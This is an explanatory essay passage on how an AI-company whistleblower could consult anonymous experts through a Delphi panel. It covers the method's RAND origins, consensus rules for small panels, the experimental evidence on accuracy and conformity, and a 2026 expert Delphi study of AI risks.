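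The bill would not protect consultation either. AIWI and a partner organisation point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) that an employer could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure, but could still use a broad agreement to frighten people beforehand. They suggest banning such agreements outright, as the SEC bans contracts that impede people from contacting it. The law firm Debevoise notes in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that the SEC has recently pursued fewer violations of that rule.

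Gitau and colleagues also want to protect outside evaluators whom a company has given access to an unreleased model, and people covered by the law who help each other report. Ganz and Koch would go further and protect anyone who assists a whistleblower or whom an employer suspects of becoming one. That comes closest to protecting someone like Ana, but her protection would still depend on what her employer thought she was about to do. A simpler rule would protect good-faith requests for advice that reveal no trade secrets. Companies would have little reason to object, because the rule would not allow anyone to reveal anything.

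A consultation can still help Ana if she reports later. All of these laws require, in slightly different words, that the insider had reasonable grounds for their belief, and a biologist's answer that the practice is dangerous would be good evidence that she did. But AIWI will delete its copy, so Ana would have to keep one herself, with the risks of having it on her own device. She could leave it with a lawyer, though giving an existing document to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

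## How a Delphi procedure works with a small panel

If AIWI finds seven people who can answer Ana's technical question, she may receive seven different answers and have to reconcile them alone. In a Delphi procedure, the experts first reconcile some of their differences through a facilitator, who passes their answers and reasons between them.

The method has four defining features:

1. Anonymity: the experts do not know who on the panel gave which answer.
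2. Repeated rounds: they answer the same question at least twice.
3. Controlled feedback: between rounds, they learn about the other answers only from the facilitator's summary.
4. A combined group answer: the facilitator calculates the panel's answer, usually as a median or an average, so the experts do not have to negotiate one.

Norman Dalkey helped invent the method at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), he explained that anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, and that controlled feedback cuts out the irrelevant talk common in meetings. Calculating the group answer reduces the pressure to conform, because the panel's median can be taken even when members still disagree.

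### Seven experts and a secret question

RAND began this work in 1948 to help the US Air Force forecast how technology would affect war. It first called the project the "Prediction Study" and later "Project Delphi", according to Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues' *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* (2023).

In the best-known early experiment, Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three quarters. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, as Mukherjee (2017) recounts in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* RAND gave them production figures and the locations of targets. The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart.

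Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, with a median of 200. By the fifth round, they ranged from 167 to 360, with a median of 276. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2.

The study remained top secret for ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, and RAND released an abridged version in 1962. In their journal article *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave the method's aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

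The seven experts' estimates converged, but nobody could check whether they were correct. Mukherjee points out that the experts could also have talked to one another between rounds. Researchers later tested the method's accuracy on questions with known answers.

Ana's panel would be the same size as RAND's but would know much less about the case. RAND could show its experts the secret figures. Ana's experts will not know what her company did, so they may disagree simply because they are imagining different companies.

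Most modern experience with Delphi also comes from medicine, where panels are often larger than Ana's and the questions are rarely secret. Khodyakov and colleagues found 19,831 journal articles on the method up to May 2022, 65% of them in medical journals.

### What Ana and the experts would consent to

AIWI has not published a procedure for the Delphi round offered in *Launching Third Opinion*, so the steps here follow general Delphi practice, adapted to Third Opinion's rules.

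Ana would have to wait longer. She would also have to let the experts read one another's comments on her question, which is a new risk. If one expert writes that the question sounds like something a particular company did last month, the summary could pass that guess to six other people. The facilitator should delete any speculation about the source. Ana could check the summary for such remarks before the experts see it, as long as she cannot change their arguments.

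Each expert would have to accept more work and let the others read their reasons, even if unsigned. They would also have to keep the others' answers secret, but AIWI already requires experts to keep the whole exchange confidential, so its terms might need little change. Experts should know in advance what will happen to their first answer if they withdraw. If one expert refuses to take part in a round, AIWI can pass that person's answer to Ana separately and run the round with the others.

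AIWI would know all the experts' names but hide them from the panel. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting studies of this kind, recognises this arrangement but warns that nobody can hold anonymous experts accountable for their individual answers.

Hiding names may not keep ratings anonymous on a panel of three to seven experts. If the facilitator reports the lowest, middle and highest ratings from a panel of three, that includes every rating, so each expert can tell what the other two gave. They may then work out who gave which rating from what people have argued in public. If only one well-known researcher has argued that companies must test every update, the others will guess that this researcher gave the highest rating.

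Written reasons reveal even more about who wrote them, because experts naturally mention their own experience. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini add in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* (2026) that experts on an anonymous panel may defer to authority if they can see one another's institutions. The facilitator can reduce both problems by grouping the reasons by argument instead of by person, paraphrasing them, and leaving out jobs and anecdotes. Paraphrasing can weaken an argument, so each expert should approve the new version of their reasons before the others read it.

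Ana may also guess who wrote which answer. If she nominated two of the experts, she has probably read their work and may recognise their arguments. An expert who wants to stay anonymous to her should know this before agreeing to take part.

### Two rounds on Ana's question

Suppose the facilitator sends seven experts this question, which leaves out the broken promise: "A developer relies on an earlier biological test result for a model that it has since trained further. How worrying is that, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)?"

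In the first round, each expert answers alone, giving a rating, the reasons for it, any assumptions, and what would change their mind. This round has to be independent because it is the facilitator's only chance to learn what each expert thinks without the others' influence.

The facilitator then writes the summary. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend giving experts the reasons as well as the average. They also recommend panels of five to 20 people, so Ana's panel of seven would be near the minimum and a panel of three would be below it.

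The results in this table are invented:

| Expert | Round one | Round two | Main reason in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | Small updates rarely matter unless they add biological data |
| B | 2 | 3 | Further training can weaken a model's refusals, but usually not by much |
| C | 3 | 4 | Persuaded by the argument about refusals |
| D | 3 | 4 | Persuaded by the argument about refusals |
| E | 4 | 4 | Raised the argument about refusals in round one |
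| F | 5 | 4 | Other safeguards would stop some misuse |
| G | 5 | 5 | Nobody should release a model without testing it |

The median, the middle rating when all seven are in order, rises from 3 to 4. The interquartile range measures how spread out the middle ratings are. One way to calculate it is to set the median aside, find the middle of the three ratings below it and of the three above it, and subtract the lower from the higher. In round one these are 2 and 5, so the interquartile range is 3. In round two they are 3 and 4, so it is 1.

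In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), Helmer described a Delphi procedure with four questionnaires that invited experts outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answers. With seven experts, who falls outside the range can be arbitrary, because it depends on how the quartiles are calculated. By the calculation above, only A is outside the range in round one. Another common method counts the median in both halves, which gives a range of 2.5 to 4.5 and puts A, B, F and G outside it. It seems fairer to ask everyone for reasons. If only the experts outside the range have to write a defence, some may change their ratings to avoid it.

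An expert who conforms to the group can make a panel look more persuaded than it is. In *Delphi Assessment*, a fierce critique published by RAND, Sackman (1974) complained of "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The facilitator can look for signs of this by comparing each expert's two ratings. If Ana's experts had drifted towards the median they saw, they would have ended up closer to 3. C and D moved away from the median and each gave a reason, which suggests that an argument persuaded them.

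The facilitator also has a lot of influence. Nasa and colleagues warn that the way a summary presents the results can steer the next round, and they suggest involving an independent methodologist. The warning applies especially to AIWI, which campaigns on corporate misconduct and would decide how much space the reassuring arguments get. An outside facilitator would help, but one more person would then know about Ana's question.

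### When has the panel agreed?

A consensus rule is the measure of agreement, fixed in advance, by which a panel is said to agree. Without one, a facilitator could look at the ratings and then choose whichever definition gives the more interesting result. Here are two rules applied to Ana's panel:

| Rule | Round one | Round two | Round two if A had withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of at most 1 | No (3) | Yes (1) | Yes (0) |
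| At least 90% within a point of the median, and over 60% on it | No (57% and 29%) | No (86% and 57%) | Yes (100% and 67%) |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study with 272 experts, uses the second rule. The rule is much stricter on a small panel. On a panel of seven, all seven experts have to be within a point of the median, because six would be only 86%, which is below the threshold. At least five have to be exactly on the median. A single expert can prevent agreement on any panel of fewer than ten.

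The first rule has the opposite weakness. On a panel of seven, it leaves out the lowest and highest ratings. Expert A could have insisted on a 1 in round two, and the panel would still have counted as agreeing that the practice was worrying.

The result can even depend on how the interquartile range is calculated. If one of the 4s in round two had been a 5, the interquartile range would have been 2 by the first method and 1 by the second. AIWI should therefore fix both the rule and the formula in advance.

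The last column shows how a dropout can make a panel appear to agree. A is the only expert more than a point from the median, so the panel passes the stricter test if A leaves after round one. Nasa and colleagues note that experts who drop out may be the more dissenting ones, and that few studies report dropouts clearly. Ana should still receive A's first answer, with a note that A did not give a second.

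A panel can also stop without agreeing. One common approach is to continue until the answers are stable, meaning that few experts are still changing them. Five of Ana's seven experts changed their ratings in round two, so their answers were not yet stable, even though they met the first consensus rule.

A third round would show whether they had, but it might not change much. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) found that opinions converge mostly between the first and second rounds. Experts also tend to drop out when there are extra rounds, according to *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook from OTexts. A sensible plan for Ana would be to stop after two rounds unless someone raises an important new argument in the second.

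### A report that keeps the disagreement

A report that told Ana only that the panel agreed on a rating of 4 would leave out most of what she needs. Sackman asked whether publishing only the interquartile range was misleading, and whether reports should also show the full spread of first-round answers. With seven experts, AIWI can easily give Ana all 14 ratings and the reasons behind them.

Nasa and colleagues argue that researchers should report persistent disagreement as carefully as consensus, because it often shows where the uncertainty is. According to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, Helmer similarly thought in the 1960s that a panel that split into two camps could still clarify an issue.

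Ana also has reason to care about dissent because she knows facts the experts don't. Expert A finds the practice only slightly worrying, assuming that the update added no biological data. If Ana knows that it added a lot, she can disregard A's rating, but if she knows that it added none, A's rating may fit her company better than the median does. The report should therefore give the assumptions behind each rating, especially the unusual ones.

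After round one, the facilitator could also act on A's point by splitting the question into two versions, one with new biological data and one without. The experts might then agree on both. This is safe if A raised the distinction, but if Ana asked for it, the experts might infer that her company had added biological data. Between rounds, she should therefore not suggest changes based on facts only she knows.

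### Ratings, probabilities and written reasons

A five-point scale suits questions about how serious something is, but the experts have to mean the same thing by each number. One expert may use 4 to mean "tell your manager" and another may use it to mean "stop the release". AIWI could attach an action to each point, such as "raise it with the safety team within a week", which would make the results easier for Ana to use.

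Probabilities work best for events that someone could eventually check. Rowe and Wright advise asking for frequencies instead where possible, because people tend to handle them better. AIWI could ask, "Out of 100 models with an update of this kind, how many would score clearly higher on a biological test?" The facilitator can take the median of the answers and give every expert equal weight, which Rowe and Wright also recommend.

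Some threshold questions have numerical answers too, and these are especially useful to someone with a secret. Suppose AIWI asks how much further training, as a percentage of the original amount, should trigger a new test. The experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%. Ana knows privately that her company's update used 8%. The median is 5%, so the company should have run the test by the panel's combined standard. But only four of the seven experts would have required it, which is a much closer result than the median suggests. (The amount of training may also matter less than the kind of data, so an expert could reasonably reject the question.)

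Numbers are less helpful for Ana's ethical question. If three ethicists think it is fine to break the promise and four think it is seriously wrong, averaging their ratings would give "somewhat wrong", which none of them believes. A Delphi round could still help by getting each side to reply to the other's best argument. The facilitator would then report the positions and reasons without a combined score.

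The legal question also needs written reasons. A lawyer can estimate the chance that a court would find a violation, but Ana mostly needs to know which law applies and which facts would decide the case. Lawyers from different countries could give different answers and all be right, so the median of their answers would be meaningless.

### Three alternatives to the classic rounds

AIWI could also use separate opinions, real-time Delphi or the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Mark Burgman, who led the workshops in Australia and New Zealand that tested experts' reputations, helped develop the IDEA protocol.

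| Method | What the experts see | Main advantage for Ana | Main risk for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate opinions | Only the question | Fast and private | Misunderstandings survive, and she has to reconcile the answers |
| Classic Delphi | A summary between rounds | Experts can respond to one another's reasons | Delay, and a biased or revealing summary |
| Real-time Delphi | Group results that update continuously | No waiting for the facilitator | On a small panel, experts can see individual answers arrive |
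| IDEA protocol | One another's first estimates, then a discussion | Experts can quickly clear up confusion | They may recognise one another |

AIWI's example describes experts giving separate opinions. This keeps their errors more independent than any of the other methods, since the experts can't copy each other. Relaying objections between two experts who disagree would add some of the benefit of a Delphi round with very little extra work.

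Real-time Delphi replaces the rounds with an online questionnaire that stays open, so experts can return and revise their answers at any time. i2Insights (2026) describes a platform called Durvey, where experts submit their judgements and can then immediately see the group's results, the spread of opinion, their own position within it and anonymous comments.

This works much better with 70 experts than with seven. When the second expert submits an answer, the "group result" contains just one other person's view. Later, anyone who checks the page often can see ratings change one at a time and may guess who has just logged in. Durvey lets organisers choose when experts see the results, so a small panel could hide everything until all the first answers are in. The procedure would then be almost a classic Delphi with a faster second round. AIWI would also have to trust the company running the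 platform with Ana's question, or host similar software itself.

In the IDEA protocol, experts first investigate the question and give a private estimate. The facilitator shows them the anonymous results and leads a discussion of the differences. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by averaging. Because the experts do not have to agree, they are under less pressure to conform than in an ordinary committee.

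The discussion would probably be useful for Ana's question, because someone could ask what "trained further" means and get an answer in minutes, whereas a Delphi panel might not discover the confusion until the summary. But experts in a small field are likely to recognise one another's voices on a call. They could hold the discussion in writing under pseudonyms, but this would be somewhat slower, and they might still recognise someone by a distinctive argument.

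### How much longer does a Delphi take?

In AIWI's example, three researchers take three weeks to answer separately. A typical three-round Delphi takes three to four months, which would be far too long for most insiders with a release approaching. However, much of that time is spent designing long questionnaires, chasing replies from large panels and analysing the results. RAND's panel of seven completed five questionnaires at weekly intervals.

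A second round need not double Ana's wait either. In the same AIWI example, the researchers answer "a few days" after they receive the question, so most of the three weeks probably goes on finding them and getting them to accept the terms, which AIWI would not have to do again. If the facilitator took two days to write the summary, the experts took a week to revise and the report took two more days, Ana would have her answer after about four and a half weeks. One slow expert could easily add another week, so AIWI should set a deadline for each round and report any expert who missed it, without naming them.

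Ana should also keep writing to AIWI between rounds, so that the 21-day deletion rule does not erase her conversation while she waits.

If Ana's company plans to release the model next week, she cannot wait for a second round. But AIWI could send her the first-round answers as they arrive and still ask the experts for a second round. Ana could act on the first answers at once if they all agreed, and use the second round to decide what to do after the release.

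## Whether Delphi rounds make judgements more accurate

A second round would keep Ana waiting about a week and a half longer, so it needs to give her a better answer than the first. People who recommend Delphi often treat three claims as one: that the rounds bring experts closer together, that they make the group's answer more accurate, and that they beat quicker methods such as averaging separate opinions. The evidence that experts converge is very strong. Accuracy usually improves too, but modestly, and Delphi's advantage over quicker methods is small enough that it may not always justify the wait.

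### Agreement comes easily

Dalkey ran the best-known early tests at RAND in 1968. His subjects were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. They answered factual questions whose answers they could only estimate, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, they saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers.

First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After feedback, the answers were much closer together but still varied widely.

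In the first round, groups that agreed more closely tended to be more accurate, and the average error grew roughly in proportion to the spread of their answers. But after feedback, a group with a given spread made larger errors than a first-round group with the same spread. Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence", since the students had moved towards one another faster than towards the truth. Ana should therefore judge how uncertain her experts are from the spread of their first answers.

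The experts' confidence may also help indicate how accurate the group's answer is. Dalkey's students rated their own competence or confidence on each question, generally from 1 to 5. Selecting the students with high ratings did not produce a more accurate subgroup, but the group's average rating was informative about its accuracy. On questions where the average was at least 3, the group was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.15 if the first answers were close together, and by a factor of nearly 5 if they were very far apart. AIWI could easily collect these ratings and give Ana the average.

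### Does the group's answer improve?

After feedback, the median answer in Dalkey's experiments moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. About 64% of the changes were improvements, and these were usually small.

Simply thinking again did not help. In two experiments, students gave second answers without seeing anyone else's, and the median answer improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16. The feedback therefore seems to have mattered.

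Delphi rounds improved accuracy in most later experiments. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with the average of separate answers, or with the same groups' first-round averages. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two.

That tally makes the case look stronger than it is. Only five of the 12 favourable studies reported a statistically significant improvement, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. The other seven found improvement more often than not, or only under certain conditions. The tally also ignores the size of the improvements, and researchers may be less likely to publish experiments that found no effect. Rowe and Wright themselves warn that the improvement is not always large and that the time and expense may outweigh it.

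In a 1971 experiment, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields, but less accurate on questions outside them. Ana's lawyer should therefore probably not take part in the round on biological tests.

The best number of rounds is unclear. In one study, accuracy rose until the fourth round, and in another it rose until the third and then fell. In one of Dalkey's experiments, accuracy peaked in the second round.

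### Delphi against meetings and markets

A meeting would be much quicker than a second round if the experts were willing to talk to one another. Dalkey compared face-to-face discussion with anonymous questionnaires using ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer, divided into two groups of five. For each of 20 questions, one group held a discussion and the other filled in anonymous questionnaires with feedback. The questionnaire group was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group on seven. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the methods were equally good, there would still be about a 13% chance of the questionnaire group being more accurate on at least 13 of the 20 questions.

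Dalkey also described a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could use any method were more accurate on two. When the Delphi groups then met to discuss some of the indices, their forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases. In Rowe and Wright's review, Delphi did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two.

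A later experiment used groups close to the size of Ana's panel. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, nearly all with four to six members. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts with play money, and the final price was the group's answer.

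| Method | How members interacted | Average error (percentage points) | Compared with meetings, over ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous estimates and comments, then a second estimate | 5.62 | Better on two, worse on none |
| Nominal group | Private estimates, a discussion, then private estimates again | 5.92 | Better on one, worse on one |
| Prediction market | Trading only | 7.07 | Better on none, worse on three |
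| Meeting | Discussion until the group settled on an answer | 7.21 | – |

The four methods did not differ statistically significantly overall. Only Delphi did significantly better overall than averaging the members' first estimates. Graefe and Armstrong called the gains from interaction modest. They also thought their set-up favoured meetings, because the students had no bosses to defer to.

A prediction market would be a poor choice for Ana anyway. The organiser has to know the right answer to pay out, and perhaps nobody will ever find out whether her company's decision was safe.

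The comparison with nominal groups is more interesting because they have the same basic structure as the IDEA protocol. Rowe and Wright found two studies in which nominal groups were more accurate than Delphi groups, one in which they were less accurate, and three with no notable difference.

In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol by asking 76 people in eight groups to forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled forecasts almost always beat those of individual members, and forecasts improved after discussion. But the researchers compared forecasts before and after discussion, not different methods, so it is unclear whether discussion helps more than a written summary.

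### Four small groups against a crowd

The best case for letting experts talk comes from a very different experiment, reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). At a live event, 5,180 people were asked eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer.

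The analysis used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of just four groups' answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 people's first answers. In a separate laboratory experiment with 100 people, the average of four groups' answers was also more accurate than the average of the crowd of 5,180.

Averaging works badly when most people make the same mistake. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, gives the example of guessing the number of Roman emperors. There were 134, but the average guess was 19.5, probably because people thought only of the famous ones. Asking another thousand people would not fix this. But in a discussion, someone can point out that most emperors were obscure.

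This seems to contradict Dalkey, who found that discussion more often made group estimates worse, but Navajas and colleagues found a benefit only when they averaged the answers of three or more groups. One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than that of ten individuals. Discussion made answers more alike within a group but more different between groups, so one group could agree on a mistake that the others did not share. Averaging several groups' answers cancelled some of those mistakes.

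Ana would therefore need at least 15 experts in three separate discussions to reproduce the result, and AIWI may struggle to find five. The experiment showed that several discussions can produce more accurate judgements than simple averaging, but it had no Delphi groups, so it didn't test whether they would also do better than anonymous written feedback.

### Who changes their mind?

Delphi should improve accuracy if the people who know least move the most. Dalkey called those who kept their first answer "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". His explanation has two assumptions:

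1. The holdouts' average is closer to the truth than the whole group's average.
2. The swingers move towards the group's average.

Suppose five experts estimate how many models out of 100 would score clearly higher on a biological test after a certain kind of update, and the true number is 20. Two experts say 20 and 24, and the other three say 44, 50 and 62, so the average is 40. If the two accurate experts keep their answers and the other three move halfway to the average, the new answers are 20, 24, 42, 45 and 51. The average falls to 36.4, which is closer to the true number, even though nobody has learned anything about biology.

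If the two accurate experts move their answers halfway to the average and the others keep theirs, the answers become 30, 32, 44, 50 and 62. The answers are now closer together, but their average has risen to 43.6, which is further from the correct answer.

Dalkey found that the holdouts did tend to be more accurate at first. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright also found that the more accurate people changed their answers less. But this explains only part of the improvement in Dalkey's data. Students also tended to move further when they were further from the truth, but their distance from the median had a much stronger effect.

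The mechanism also depends on how the facilitator combines the answers. If experts move towards the median without passing it, the median does not change. In Ana's invented panel, the median rose from 3 to 4 only because two experts who were on it moved away.

The evidence is mixed on whether confident experts hold out because they know more. One early study found that confident panellists changed their judgements less, while Rowe and Wright found no such relationship. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panellists may treat another person's confidence as a sign of status, though it is a poor guide to expertise. AIWI could give Ana the average confidence rating without showing the experts each other's ratings.

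### Reasons or numbers?

The facilitator can feed back the panel's numbers, its reasons or both. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright showed people only averages, only reasons, or nothing before they answered again. Those who saw reasons were the least willing to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to become more accurate, and their group improved the most. People in the other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to make them more accurate.

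Rowe and Wright returned to the subject in 2005, with McColl, in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), they found that both statistical feedback and arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback. Statistical feedback alone may therefore help more than the 1996 result suggests.

Dalkey, however, found no benefit from reasons. He asked only the people with extreme answers to give reasons, and they were students guessing at almanac facts, so they may have had few useful ones. Ana's experts should have much better reasons. A biologist might explain, for example, that an earlier test measured knowledge that the update could hardly have affected.

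A larger experiment gives some reason for doubt. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events, including whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each person then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons. In every case, two-thirds of these answers disagreed with the person's own.

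In a study by Bolger and colleagues, people changed only about one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, and on one question many more people switched to the wrong answer than to the right one. The researchers concluded that more persuasive arguments do not necessarily produce more accurate forecasts.

However, the researchers had constructed the opposing majority regardless of who was right, so people with the correct answer saw a majority for the wrong one. In a real panel of experts, the majority would presumably be right more often than wrong, so moving towards it would help more often.

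### When the majority wins anyway

Bolger's participants were stubborn, but people in other experiments have followed the group too readily. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a multiple-choice experiment in which participants saw only an anonymous summary of the group's answers. They still influenced one another substantially, even on questions of pure logic, and the group's accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. Anonymous experts could be influenced in the same way, because they can still see which answer is popular.

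*The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) finds that social influence on yes-or-no questions is most likely to enlarge the majority, whether or not the majority is right. This can happen even when numerical estimates become more accurate.

Ana's panel could easily run into this problem. In the earlier example, her company's update had used 8% further training, and seven experts gave the percentage that should trigger a new biological test. Suppose that in a second round every expert moves halfway towards the median:

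| | Experts' thresholds | Median | Experts who would have required the test at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% | 5% | Four of seven |
| Round two | 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 5%, 7.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% | 5% | Six of seven |

The experts have offered no new evidence and the median has not moved, but the majority has grown from four of the seven experts to six. Ana might reasonably raise the matter with her manager because she thinks six experts support her, when really only four do. AIWI should therefore tell her why each expert moved, and should not accept "I was further out than the others" as a reason.

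### Sackman's attack and the replies

Sackman thought problems like these were fatal to Delphi. He compared it with professional standards for experiments and questionnaires and judged it "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated". He accepted that it might be useful for generating ideas informally, but otherwise wanted researchers to replace it with rigorous questionnaires. *Delphi Critique*, the book version of his argument, covers expert selection, sampling, questionnaire reliability and the accountability of anonymous panellists.

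Two replies to Sackman appeared in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many people had run Delphi studies badly, but argued that this did not discredit the method itself. Joseph Coates said that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was meant to help people deliberate rather than to produce scientific data.

Goldschmidt's point is fair. Rowe and Wright report that other critics also faulted the early studies, including those at RAND, for ambiguous questions and superficial analysis. But a method that people often use badly still needs some evidence that it works when they use it well. Most of the controlled experiments that could provide it came after Sackman wrote, and they support Delphi more than he expected.

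Coates's reply may suit Ana better than it suits a forecaster. If she mainly wants to understand the arguments, it doesn't matter much whether the second median is more accurate than the first. But then she has no reason to treat the median as a verdict, and relaying objections between two experts might be enough.

Rowe and Wright add that laboratory tests may underrate Delphi because researchers usually test a weak version of it, with students as panellists, trivia questions and only averages as feedback. This is a good objection, but if the experiments didn't test proper Delphi, their favourable results don't show that proper Delphi works.

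Some of Sackman's standards, such as random sampling, make little sense for Ana, because only a handful of people build biological tests for AI models. His demand for reliability is harder to dismiss, since Ana would want to know whether five other experts would have told her the same thing. In Dalkey's data, agreement between pairs of similar groups rose steadily as the groups grew from three to 11 members, so a panel of five is more likely than a larger one to give an answer that depends on which experts were available.

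### How much carries over to five specialists?

Graefe and Armstrong's groups were about the same size as Ana's panel, but there is almost no good evidence on whether Delphi works better with five people or nine. The two studies that compared panel sizes directly found no consistent effect, and one of them had only one panel of each size. According to Bolger and colleagues, a researcher would need 60 panels of each size, or 840 people in total, to detect a moderate difference between panels of five and nine.

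Specialists also differ from students in ways that could make Delphi work better or worse. They have real knowledge to exchange, and Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to help much more when each person knew something different. But specialists who trained in the same field may share a mistake, as the crowd did with the Roman emperors. They may also hold out for the wrong reason, because they have defended a position in public.

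The biggest gap is that Dalkey's experiments did not test value judgements, as he said plainly. All of his questions had a correct answer. He thought value judgements might still be worth combining if the judgements formed a reasonable pattern rather than being scattered at random, people's answers moved closer together after feedback, and similar groups reached similar conclusions.

A panel could pass those tests and still be wrong. Five ethicists could agree closely with each other and with five more because all ten had learned the same theory. Dalkey also noted some evidence that people hardly converge when they are only saying how they feel about a question. If Ana's experts quickly agree on how worrying a skipped test is, they may be treating that as a factual question, or they may be conforming.

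"How worrying is it?" is partly a question of fact and partly one of values. The experiments give Ana some reason to trust a second round on how much an update can change a model's abilities, but almost none on how much risk a company should be allowed to take without telling anyone. AIWI could ask experts the two questions separately and run another round only on the factual one.

Even there, a second round is worth the delay mainly when the first answers show that the experts could learn something from one another. One may have read the question differently, or know about a test result that the others haven't seen. If all five give similar answers for similar reasons, Ana would do better to take the median of their first answers and avoid the week-and-a-half delay.

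## Delphi panels on AI risk, human and simulated

Most experiments on Delphi's accuracy used students and questions with known answers. Since 2025, researchers have also run panels on AI risk with the kind of specialists Ana needs. Nobody can check most of the specialists' answers yet, so these panels can't show whether Delphi makes specialists more accurate. They are better evidence of how many specialists agree to take part and how they respond to one another's reasons.

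### 272 experts on 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the full results. Ana's seven experts failed to meet the strict consensus rule used for this panel.

Participants needed either two years' experience in a relevant role, such as at an AI lab, a think tank or a government AI agency, or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. They then said which of the 24 risks they knew about, and for most questions they rated only those. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This screening is reasonable for a broad survey but too loose for Ana's panel. For example, 120 people said they knew about dangerous capabilities, but many of them have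 probably never built a biological test.

The researchers found people through their own database, nominations by participants, an open form and professional networks. They could track invitations only for the first two, and 163 of the 826 people invited that way (20%) took part. In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add reasons. In October and November, they saw histograms of the group's answers and the anonymous comments, with an AI-generated summary at the top, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

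To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. Assuming no extra precautions, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Assuming pragmatic precautions, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

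These averages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that experts may be especially worried about their own specialities. Ana's panel could have the same problem, since someone who has spent years on biological tests presumably thinks they matter.

It is unclear how much the rounds changed anyone's mind. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, but their results don't show how far ratings moved. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, because the later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, so keeping a rating took less effort than changing it. The averages could also have moved without anyone changing their mind, because 58 experts dropped out. Some experts clearly read the comments, since they argued with them. One thought the others were overlooking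 how often users deliberately prompt AI to produce toxic content.

The consensus rule is also inconsistent. In the main text, at least 90% of ratings must be within one point of the median and over 60% must equal it. In the supplement, the second threshold is 50%, and the chart captions include only the 90% condition.

The choice of rule affects one of the main findings, that experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating for an actor's vulnerability was 5 out of 5, compared with 14% when it was 3. This difference may be partly arithmetic. If the median is 5, more than half of the ratings must be 5, so the 50% condition is automatically met. If the median is 3, the ratings could be 30% twos, 40% threes and 30% fours, which would fail the condition even though every rating is within a point of the median. Without the 50% condition, the arithmetic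 favours the middle of the scale, so the finding is more impressive.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

The panel judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable to AI risks, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues think experts disagreed about vulnerability and responsibility for different reasons.

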